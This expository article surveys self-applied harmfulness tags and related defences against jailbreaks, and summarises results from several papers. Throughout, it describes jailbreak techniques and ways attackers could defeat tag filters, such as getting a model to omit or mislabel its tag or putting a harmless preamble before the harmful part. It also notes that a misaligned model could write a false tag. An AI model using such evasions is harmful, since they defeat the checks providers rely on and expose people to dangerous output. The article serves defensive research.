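# Self-applied harmfulness tags as a defence against jailbreaks

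## What a self-applied harmfulness tag is and how it is used

A harmfulness tag is a word or token by which a language model marks its own output as harmful or harmless. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes.) The company that runs the model, called the provider, places a small program called the tag filter between the model and the user. The filter looks for the tag, removes it, and passes or blocks the answer. Researchers have proposed this as a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent.

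### Jailbreaks and the two usual defences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists several simple jailbreaks: writing the request in a cipher, translating it into a language that the safety training barely covered, filling the prompt with invented examples of compliance, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. According to the report, many leading models now resist most of these, but attackers keep finding new ones.

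Resistance to jailbreaks varies greatly between developers' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 composed by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of serious misuse, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 by random search and 385 with expert guidance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All these attacks were static, meaning they were fixed in advance without regard to the defence. The test therefore doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

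Developers usually respond to jailbreaks in two ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, often including known jailbreaks in the training. This works best on attacks the developer has already seen. They also run a separate classifier (or guard model) that judges the prompt or the first model's answer. A classifier needs extra computation, and attackers can target it too.

The tag is a third option that combines features of both. In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had the model itself judge harmfulness, as in refusal training, but had it check the finished answer, as an output classifier does. They argued for this partly because classifiers performed badly, citing a 2023 finding that most of them cut harmful output under jailbreaks by only about 5%. That figure is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the filtering of inputs and outputs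 as very effective against misuse, and Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on both. Tags should now be compared with classifiers that are probably much better than the ones they were meant to replace.

### One request through the tag filter

Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a weapon and wraps the request in a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training. In the Self-Guard system the model writes its answer, and the provider holds the text back. The model has learned to end every answer with the word "harmful" or "harmless" in square brackets, and a standing instruction in the prompt reminds it to do so. The filter then searches the end of the text for the tag and does one of three things:

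1. If the tag is "harmless", the filter deletes the tag and sends the rest to the user.
2. If the tag is "harmful", the filter discards the answer and sends a fixed message in its place.
3. If it finds no tag, it issues a warning.

Wang and colleagues note that the whole filter fits in fewer than ten lines of Python. The third branch is awkward because its warning doesn't determine whether the user gets the text. Releasing untagged answers gives attackers a reason to make the model omit its tag, but withholding them blocks good answers whenever the model omits the tag by mistake or a length limit cuts the answer off before the tag.

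A later design, *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), mostly avoids the problem. The program waits for the token that marks the end of an answer, adds that token itself if the model has not produced it, and then has the model predict one more token, "safe" or "harm". Because the program fixes where the label must appear, it gets a label even if an attacker has persuaded the model not to label its answer, provided the program compares only those two words. The user sees the answer unchanged if the label is "safe" and a stock apology if it is "harm".

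The filter works on top of refusal training, so the tag only has to catch what the refusals let through. Two rates describe how well it does so. The true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags wrongly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end with a harmful answer reaching the user. If a fraction r of attempts gets a harmful answer out of the model, then

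ASR = r × (1 − true positive rate).

With r at 20% and a true positive rate of 90%, for example, the ASR is 2%. The true positive rate has to be measured on the answers that got past the refusals. A jailbreak that confuses the model about the request may well confuse it about the label too, in which case a rate measured on ordinary harmful text will be too high.

### Where the tag stands, how the provider reads it, and what it triggers

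Experiments on tags differ mainly in these respects, and a result for one arrangement need not carry over to another.

If the tag comes before the answer, the model can base it only on the prompt. A tag at the end can take the whole answer into account, but the provider must then hold the text back until the model has finished, because a user who sees the answer streamed word by word will have read it before the tag arrives. *Reactivating Alignment* (October 2026), a defence that uses a detector instead of a tag, treats waiting for the complete output as impractical. It runs the detector at intervals of a fixed number of tokens and stops the answer once the detector finds harm. A tag can work similarly if it may appear anywhere in the answer. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to make a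 special "red flag token" probable at any point in a harmful answer.

Developers can also put the tag into pretraining text, the text from which a model first learns language. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful passages, enough to cover 5% of each passage's length, and never in safe ones. The model learns that the token is likely to appear near harmful text, rather than learning to judge an answer, and the provider can use that likelihood later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same annotation and varies when in pretraining it and other safety measures begin.

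As for reading the tag, the simplest way is to see whether the model has written it. The alternative is to look at its probability. At every step the model computes a score z, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The provider can flag the answer whenever p(tag) exceeds a threshold T, whether or not the model goes on to write the tag. Alternatively, the provider can add a constant b to the tag's logit, which multiplies the odds of the tag, p(tag)/(1 − p(tag)), by exp(b). If the program picks the more likely of two labels, adding b is equivalent to setting T to 1/(1 + exp(b)). For example, a bias of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, so the program flags any answer with p(tag) above roughly 1.8%.

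By reading probabilities, a provider can act on a tag that the model would almost never write. Xhonneux and colleagues set their thresholds at 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for a third. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. The increase in false flags should be larger when the filter checks every position, because a long harmless answer has many positions where the probability could exceed the threshold, and one is enough to flag it.

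*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) could be classed as either a self-applied tag or a separate classifier. It adds a trained token after the answer, and a small classifier computes the probability of a jailbreak from the model's internal state at that token. The model does most of the processing, but the label comes from the classifier rather than from the model's vocabulary. For a sequence of 2,000 tokens, the check takes about a thousandth of the generation time.

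A tag can trigger actions other than blocking. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model writes a reset token after beginning an unsafe answer, then starts again, and the system discards everything up to and including that token before the user sees the result. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that this is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is at fault, and has the model go back and replace just the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses two tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for how far to go back. Maini and colleagues use their tag to steer what the model writes. Their program keeps several candidate continuations during generation, drops the half with the highest tag probability at each step, and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. With this method, the user never sees a tag or a block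 message, and the model usually doesn't write the tag at all.

| Method | Source | Place of the tag | What the program reads | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guard | Wang and colleagues | End of the answer | Written tag | Release, replace or warn |
| STShield | Wang and colleagues | After the end-of-answer token | One predicted token | Release or replace |
| Red flag token | Xhonneux and colleagues | Anywhere in the answer | Probability against a threshold | Flag the answer for filtering |
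| Reset token | *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* | After an unsafe beginning | Written token | Restart |
| Tagged pretraining | Maini and colleagues | In harmful training text | Probability at each step | Steer |

### Refusal tokens label behaviour

The refusal token is similar to the harmfulness tag and easy to confuse with it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to begin each answer with a "refuse" token if a refusal followed and a "respond" token otherwise. They wanted providers to be able to adjust the refusal rate without retraining. The provider chooses a threshold, and when the probability of the refuse token exceeds it, the program emits that token and the model usually goes on to refuse.

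A refusal token labels what the model is about to do, whereas a harmfulness tag labels what the text contains. The difference matters most when a jailbreak succeeds. If a model complies with a request for weapon instructions, the correct behaviour label is "respond", so a filter that looks for "refuse" misses the answer. The correct harmfulness tag for the same answer is "harmful". Conversely, a model should decline to say when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man* (H. G. Wells wrote it), even though the question is harmless. Xhonneux and colleagues draw the same contrast, and expected refusal tokens in their original form to do about as well against attacks as ordinary safety training. For a fairer comparison, they built a variant that puts a harmfulness token in the first position.

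The experiments by Jain and colleagues support this, since they mostly concern things other than harm. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on general conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which are harmless questions that resemble ones the model should refuse. The test set had 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 it should answer. Adding the token raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and needless refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940. Needless refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. The model refused 99.2% of the safety questions without the token and 99.5% with it, so nearly all of the gain came from other categories, such as unanswerable or incomplete questions.

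In the same work, a model with a single refuse token and T set to 0.1 refused more in every category, but it also refused 22.8% of the harmless contrast questions. With separate tokens for different kinds of refusal, lowering the threshold for only the two weakest categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and increased needless refusals only slightly, from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The token also does not guarantee a matching answer, because the model generates the token first and will sometimes mispredict what it goes on to write. After a refuse token, a judging model classed 1,019 answers as refusals and 29 as responses. After a respond token, it classed 277 as responses and 46 as refusals. Many of the 29 came from requests for the model's personal opinion, where the model said it had none and then summarised the public debate, which seems a reasonable answer.

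Jain and colleagues assumed a user without malicious intent, but they noted that someone who can place the respond token at the end of the prompt, or at the start of the answer, may be able to make the model comply. They say users of an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, should therefore have no access to the token.

### Access levels and open weights

That remedy depends on what the provider controls. A user with black-box access can only send prompts and receive answers. Gray-box access adds features such as seeing the probabilities of ordinary tokens, or prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from them. A user with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Xhonneux and colleagues also consider a user who can fine-tune the model through the provider's interface without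 having the weights. In all the settings for which they propose the red flag token, the provider sees the output and its probabilities first and removes the special token before anything reaches the user. This helps against prefilling because the filter can score the prefilled words along with the rest.

Authors do not all use the terms in the same way. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe the attackers of STShield as having black-box access, yet allow them to probe output probabilities, which normally requires gray-box access, and gradients, which normally requires white-box access. Before comparing results, it helps to check what the attacker in each experiment could do.

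With white-box access the defence stops working, however accurate the tag is. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available, runs the model and any filter on their own machine, so they can leave the filter out or read the answer with the word "harmful" still attached. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore exclude white-box settings from the intended use of their method, since a harmful answer is just as usable with a flag on it. Restarting also fails, because the user can read the draft that the provider's program would have thrown away, and steering depends on a decoding program that the user can replace with an ordinary one.

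Refusal training is part of the weights, so an attacker has to do some work to remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as fairly easy, since malicious users can undo the safety fine-tuning or delete the protective code. Tags in pretraining text might also leave some protection in the weights. Maini and colleagues found lower attack success even without the steering program, but they had also trained those models on rewritten harmful text and on refusals, so the comparison does not isolate the tag's effect. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still run a tag filter on its own service, but the filter does not protect copies hosted elsewhere.

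## Why labelling an answer might be easier than refusing a request

The main theoretical argument for tags is that a model has more to go on when it labels an answer than when it decides whether to give one. Wang and colleagues express this as a comparison of two conditional probabilities. Let i be the standing instruction in the prompt, q the user's question, a the answer and t the tag at its end. A model that relies on refusal training draws its answer, whether or not it is a refusal, from

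p(a | i, q),

while a model that labels its finished answer draws the tag from

p(t | i, q, a).

The tag can depend on everything the refusal depended on, plus the text of the answer.

The comparison is slightly simplified, because a model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, and could in principle stop halfway through a harmful answer. But models that have begun to comply often carry on, which is why prefilling works. The tag also has an advantage that the formulas don't capture. If a jailbreak demands an answer that opens with "Absolutely", a refusal is unlikely to follow that opening, however harmful the model judges the request to be. After a finished answer, the model only has to choose between two labels, and either one can follow the text.

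### What the answer adds

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. Only the second answer needs blocking. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and measures how often judging the prompt gives a different result from judging the answer. Seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answered the same 6,000 prompts, and a judging model labelled the answers. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

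Part of this gap arises because two of the four source datasets define "malicious" as an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not involve a request for anything harmful. Still, a filter can't determine from the prompt alone which models will comply. Mishra and colleagues also found that the classifiers they trained performed better when they were also given the answer.

### Why labelling need not compete with helpfulness

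Refusal training has to replace the model's whole answer, so that it writes an apology where it would have written instructions. This can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that a flag requires a much smaller change, since the model only has to add one token to an answer it would have written anyway. In training, they penalise changes to the rest of the text. Wang and colleagues go further, saying that the model can always give a detailed answer because the filter will catch the harmful ones.

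I think the argument holds for the model's abilities, but less clearly for the user. A wrongly flagged answer is as useless to the user as a needless refusal, so part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety moves from training to setting the filter's threshold. Tagging also doesn't help when the model needlessly refuses to answer. To reduce those refusals, a developer would have to weaken the refusal training, and the filter would then have to catch harmful answers that the model used to refuse to write.

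### Two failures instead of one

The earlier formula for the attack success rate can be rewritten as two conditions that an attacker has to meet, a harmful answer and a harmless tag on it:

P(success) = P(harmful answer) × P(harmless tag | harmful answer).

If the filter releases untagged answers, the second factor must also include the chance that the tag is missing.

In an invented example, a jailbreak gets a harmful answer 60% of the time, and the model mislabels 10% of those answers as harmless. The attacker succeeds in 60% × 10% = 6% of attempts, a tenth of the rate without the tag. If the attacker then finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer 95% of the time, and the model mislabels 60% of those answers, the success rate rises to 95% × 60% = 57%. That is almost as high as the first jailbreak's 60% without the tag.

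The formula does not assume independence, but it is easy to misuse by multiplying averages taken across prompts. If a developer tests both invented prompts equally often, the average chance of a harmful answer is 77.5% and the average chance of a mislabel is 35%. Multiplying these averages gives 27%, but the true average success rate is 31.5%, because the prompt more likely to produce a harmful answer is also more likely to produce a mislabel. An adaptive attacker would use only that prompt and succeed 57% of the time.

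An attacker who succeeds on 6% of attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. However, the filter would flag 54 answers for every 6 it let through, so a provider who counts flagged answers would probably notice the attack.

### How far the two failures go together

The benefit of the tag depends on whether a prompt that stops the model from refusing also stops it from labelling its answer as harmful. Some evidence comes from work on models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. Researchers average these states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a "direction", and the position of a new state along it indicates whether the model represents the prompt as harmful. Researchers can find a direction for refusal in the same way.

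Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions in their internal state. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it. In one experiment, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which is close to asking for a tag. The model was supposed to reply "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the internal state of a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The label therefore seems to depend on something other than the tendency to refuse, so an attack on one could leave the other intact.

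Whether a model's internal harmfulness signal still classes a jailbreak prompt as harmful varies with the attack. Zhao and colleagues tested this on prompts that had already jailbroken three older models. The attacks were optimised strings of tokens added to the request (suffixes), persuasive rewordings, and ready-made jailbreak texts with a slot for the request (templates).

| Model | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
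|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2 Instruct 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Against suffixes, the two failures rarely occur together. Against persuasion, the signal missed between 25% and 58% of the successful jailbreaks, and the upper end is close to the bad case in the invented example. The signal also missed about 41% of the plain harmful requests that Llama 3 had accepted without any jailbreak, and about 45% of those that Qwen 2 had accepted. These figures describe a reading of the model's internal state before it had produced any answer, rather than a written tag.

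A harmfulness tag at the end of an answer might work better than refusing the request, because the harm may be plainer in the answer than in a carefully worded prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona; PAIR, which rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which hides it in code. While the model read the prompt, DAN suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, its internal states under DAN and PAIR resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. Under CodeAttack both signals stayed weaker, but the states were still distinct from those for harmless text.

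This is probably the best support for the idea that a model can label what it failed to refuse. It somewhat overstates how well tags would work, because Chua and colleagues measured each attack's signal at the position in the answer where it peaked, which isn't known in advance when filtering by tag. The CodeAttack result also suggests that a disguise can carry over from the prompt into the answer.

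Chua and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, both in the prompt and during the answer. They report that this cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. If refusals closely track the model's recognition of harm after this training, the remaining jailbreaks should mostly be ones that suppress that recognition. A tag would then add less, because it needs the same recognition.

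The attacker's prompt can also cause both failures more directly. The tag's probability is conditional on q, the attacker's prompt, so whatever the attacker wrote to obtain the answer is still in the context when the model chooses the tag. The prompt can also include text aimed at the tag itself. A separate classifier that sees only the answer avoids most of this influence, but it can't judge an answer such as "yes, in equal parts" without the request. Xhonneux and colleagues claim that adding their flag to a classifier reduces correlated failures, which seems plausible if the two judge from different information.

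### A theorem about behaviours that remain possible

Even a very accurate tag may be open to attack in principle. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour rare doesn't prevent a prompt from bringing it out.

They assume that a scoring function gives every sentence a value from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. They then treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

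P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The weight α can be tiny but must be above zero. The bad part must have an expected score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also stay distinguishable, which means that on text drawn from P₋, the log of the ratio of each further sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be more than β on average.

The proof works like Bayesian updating. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

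α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

An attacker who writes sentences typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly exp(β) per sentence, so a small α doesn't hold out for long. The theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. For Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences.

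Similar results have been proved for some common protections. A fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required attack in proportion to the prompt's length. Sampling n answers and keeping the best one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the attack. The sampling result is less damaging to filters, because sampling always returns one of the answers, while a filter with perfect judgement could block all n.

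A tag filter's judgement is imperfect because the same model writes both the answer and the tag. Wang and colleagues concede that there could always be a prompt that leads the model to write a harmful answer and label it harmless. In the theorem's terms, the bad behaviour is now a harmful answer followed by the wrong tag. Tag training can make this combination much rarer than harmful answers alone, but if it keeps some weight and the other assumptions hold, a long enough prompt will still produce it. If training cut α by a factor of 10,000 and left β at 5, the attacker would need about two more sentences. However, β may not stay the same. Wolf and colleagues found it about five times larger in a chat model than in the pretrained model, and conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

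The theorem's assumptions are stronger than those in the usual summary, that anything with a nonzero probability can be prompted. The bad part of the model has to stay bad under every prompt, and it isn't obvious that a real model contains a part that reliably mislabels its own harmful answers. The theorem uses a score for each sentence, so applying it to a whole answer with a tag requires a larger unit of text and new values of α and β. The proof shows that a prompt exists by drawing it from P₋, but it doesn't give an attacker access to P₋.

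Wolf and colleagues partly answered the last objection by experiment. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, prompted the original model with text from the copy, and found that the original turned disagreeable after about five sentences. Being disagreeable is much milder than giving weapon instructions under a false label, so we can't use that figure to predict how many sentences the latter would take. I think the theorem is a good reason not to promise that a tag can't fail, but weak evidence about how often it will.

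### Would an outside filter escape these limits?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns what one model can be made to write, so it doesn't directly cover a separate classifier. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved two limits on separate filters under cryptographic assumptions. One applies to filters that read the prompt and run much faster than the model. An attacker can hide a request in a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a set amount of computation to open. Ball and colleagues construct a model that has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, while the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

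A self-applied tag avoids this problem because the model that solved the puzzle also writes the tag. Xhonneux and colleagues argue on practical grounds that the defence should sit inside the model and improve with it, because attackers can use a model's new abilities, such as reading rare languages, to get around defences. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. However, they treat the model as untrusted, and a misaligned model could write a false tag.

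Their second result limits how much seeing the answer can help. They grant that an output filter has more information than a prompt filter, and that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. But they prove that in some cases no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even with more computing time than the model had. Their informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. An end tag would face the same difficulty, because having the full text helps only if the harm is recognisable in it.

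### Delay against information

The advantage of p(t | i, q, a) is greatest when a is complete, which is also when the wait is longest. If the model labels after the first k tokens, it draws the tag from

p(t | i, q, a₁ … a_k).

If the model tags its answer after writing k tokens, the tag judges only the prompt when k = 0 and is an end tag when k equals the answer's length. As a hypothetical example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. A provider using an end tag shows the user nothing for those 12 seconds, and if the tag is "harmful", it has paid for an answer it discards. With a single check after 200 tokens, the wait is 4 seconds, but the remaining 400 tokens reach the user unchecked.

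*ForeSight* (2026) uses the model's internal state after the first token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. This causes almost no delay, but the prediction has to rely mainly on the prompt and on whatever the model's state already indicates about the rest of the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their flag to appear immediately after the request. The model then had to judge the prompt, and the flag also became more probable in refusals, where there is nothing to block. For two of their three models, they therefore trained the flag only beyond a minimum distance into the answer.

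There may be a reasonable compromise between these extremes, since Mishra and colleagues found that about the first third of an answer carries most of the signal. But they tested classifiers on answers cut off at fixed points, without an attacker trying to exploit the cutoff. They point out that someone who knows when the check happens could ask for a harmless preamble so that the harmful part comes after it. They suggest holding back the opening tokens until the first check and still rejecting prompts in the most severe categories outright.

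A provider can also release the text in blocks, each one only after it passes a check. In the invented example, blocks of 100 tokens would reduce the wait to about 2 seconds. But the flag can come too late when harm builds up gradually. If the first four steps of a procedure look harmless and only the fifth makes the purpose clear, the user already has four steps when the flag appears. With an end tag the user would have none of them, so the longer wait makes most sense where partial instructions are already dangerous.

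## Asking an unmodified model to judge its own answer

The simplest way to test whether a model can label what it failed to refuse is to show it a harmful answer or a jailbreak prompt, with no extra training, and ask whether the text is harmful. If the model already judges this correctly, tag training only has to teach it to write the verdict in a fixed form; otherwise, the training also has to teach it to recognise harmful text.

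### A second query about the finished answer

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They put each finished answer into a new prompt and asked a fresh copy of the model whether the text contained harmful content. They told it to reply "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". The prompt left out the user's request and the jailbreak, so the label came from p(t | i, a) rather than p(t | i, q, a).

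The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. Most of Llama 2's harmful answers came from making it continue from a compliant opening sentence, while GPT-3.5's came from requests wrapped in fictional or well-meaning scenarios. When the question of whether the text was harmful came after the text, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its harmless answers, and Llama 2 flagged 9%. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet. Even with the question at the end, it flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

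Phute and colleagues conclude that the second query reduces attack success to "virtually 0". They inferred this from the 98%, but they had only 50 harmful answers per model, so one miss is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. The Llama 2 sample was also easy to judge, because many of the model's continuations were not harmful and the researchers picked out the explicitly harmful ones by hand. They tried to include optimised suffixes but couldn't get that attack to work.

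The attacks were all static, and they aimed only at getting an answer. Nobody tried to make the answer look harmless to the judge, for example by having the model write it in a cipher or add a reassuring note. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024), which also has models judge inputs and outputs, acknowledges that attacks on the judge exist. The result therefore shows that two older models could recognise blatant harm when the attacker's prompt was hidden from them, but it provides little evidence about how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows of the second query.

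Later results are much less favourable. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang et al., 2025) used the second query as a baseline on three newer small models, against seven published jailbreak methods. Average attack success fell from 74% to 25% on Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 29% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 57% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B. If the query worked only by catching harmful answers, its true positive rates were about 66%, 57% and 87%, instead of 98%. It did worst against CodeAttack, which still succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma 2 and 82% on Qwen 2.5.

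The query also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 69% to 50% on Gemma 2 and from 75% to 59% on Llama 3.1, probably because the judge blocked harmless answers. Ding and colleagues describe the judge as assessing the model's response, but the template they print has a slot for the user's prompt, so it is not certain what the judge read.

### Recognising a request and answering it anyway

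Ding and colleagues mainly studied the request rather than the answer. They used 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that rewords a request and hides it inside another task, such as filling in the missing cells of a table about mail fraud. They gave each prompt to a model twice, once asking whether the prompt was harmful and once letting the model respond. They call the difference between the two success rates the discrimination–generation gap. The last column of the table follows from their breakdown of individual prompts.

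| Model | Recognised as harmful | Answered safely | Recognised, among those answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | over 99% |

The last column matters most for tags, because a tag is only needed when the model has failed to refuse. For four of the five models the figure is 85% or more, which is good evidence that a jailbreak can prevent refusal and leave recognition mostly intact. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised 76% of the prompts it answered safely but only 56% of those it answered unsafely, so its failures to refuse and to recognise tended to occur together.

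There are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit in practice. First, Ding and colleagues chose ReNeLLM partly because it succeeds so often, and an attack selected for defeating refusals will show a wide gap. Second, all 500 prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. The spreadsheet example shows that a model can be biased towards that answer.

Their defence, SAGE, tries to close the gap by putting both tasks into one prompt. It places two sets of instructions, which they call modules, before the user's request:

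1. The analysis module tells the model to look for explicit or implicit harm and for attempts to bypass its guidelines. It then has the model break nested requests into parts and check whether an innocent-looking task contains a harmful one.
2. The response module tells the model to refuse, with a reason, if it finds anything harmful, and otherwise to help.

SAGE outputs an ordinary answer or a refusal, with no tag for a filter to read, because the model doesn't write out its analysis. The model makes only one pass, so SAGE took 4 to 7 seconds per request on the three small models, compared with 12 to 27 seconds for the second query.

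Ding and colleagues tested SAGE against seven attacks, using 50 harmful requests for each. The attacks included ReNeLLM, CodeAttack, optimised suffixes, automatic rewriting and ready-made templates. Average attack success fell to 5% on Gemma 2 and 1% on both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The highest success rates were both on Gemma 2, where 18% of the template attacks and 14% of the rewriting attacks still worked. On GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used only two of the attacks, and neither succeeded on any request. MMLU scores fell by one to three points on the small models.

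These rates come from a keyword count, which treats any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. This can greatly overstate an attack's success. When Ding and colleagues removed the response module from Gemma 2, CodeAttack's success rate was 86% by this count. But GPT-4o, which they also used to rate harm from 1 to 5, gave the same answers an average of 1.16, so most of them must have been nearly harmless. SAGE's low rates look more reliable, since its average harm scores are also close to 1. However, all seven attacks are older than SAGE, and none was designed to get around its instructions.

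Ding and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause of the gap. They took the internal state at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to two dimensions. Jailbreaks moved harmful requests towards harmless ones, and adding the instruction to judge moved them back. They also deleted tokens one at a time to see which most affected the output. The 15 most influential tokens covered 16% of the words in the original harmful request when Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 were answering, and 33% when they were judging. This suggests that being asked to judge makes a model give more weight to the harmful part of a prompt and less to the task wrapped around it. A tag at the end of an answer might benefit from the same shift, but Ding and colleagues didn't test that.

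### Reading a grade from number tokens

A written yes or no doesn't show how close the model was to giving the other verdict. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model grade the user's query from 0 to 100, and reads the probabilities of the number tokens rather than the number the model writes. By default, the model that will answer the query also grades it. This happens before any answer exists, so the grade is a self-applied label on the prompt.

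The program asks for two grades, one for how malicious the query is and one for how benign it is. For each, it takes the model's scores for the number tokens at the first output position, turns them into probabilities p(v) that sum to 1 over the numbers alone, and computes the expected grade

s = Σ v × p(v).

In the standard version it first drops all but the 20 or so most probable numbers. It then combines the two grades:

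score = ½ × s(malicious) + ½ × (100 − s(benign)),

and blocks the query if the score exceeds 50. Suppose a question about killing a computer process gets a malicious grade of 60 because of the word "killing", but a benign grade of 80. The malicious grade alone would block it, whereas the combined score is 40 and the query passes.

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on Llama 3 8B against six kinds of attack, including manual jailbreaks, optimised suffixes, requests in Bengali and conversations that approach the harmful goal over several turns. It reduced average attack success from 9.98% to 0.11%. The model already resisted most of these attacks without SelfGrader, so the share of attack prompts that got past SelfGrader itself is more informative. This share was 2.51% on average and 11.75% for the Bengali requests. On four sets of harmless prompts, including 1,000 chosen because they look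 harmful, the false positive rate was 1.91%. Grading took 0.77 seconds.

Much of this performance comes from the prompt, which contains graded example queries. Without the examples, 70.27% of the attack prompts passed, although the false positive rate also fell, to 0.70%. Lowering the threshold might block some of those attacks. Without the benign grade, only 1.16% of attacks passed, but the model blocked 29.26% of harmless prompts.

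The examples also determine what counts as harm. When Zhang and colleagues added examples that treated medical questions as forbidden, the share of questions blocked from one medical exam set rose from 0.42% to 94.31%, while false positives on general instructions barely changed. This is useful for a provider with unusual rules. It also means a good SelfGrader score shows that the model can apply a rubric, but not necessarily that it already had a reliable idea of harm.

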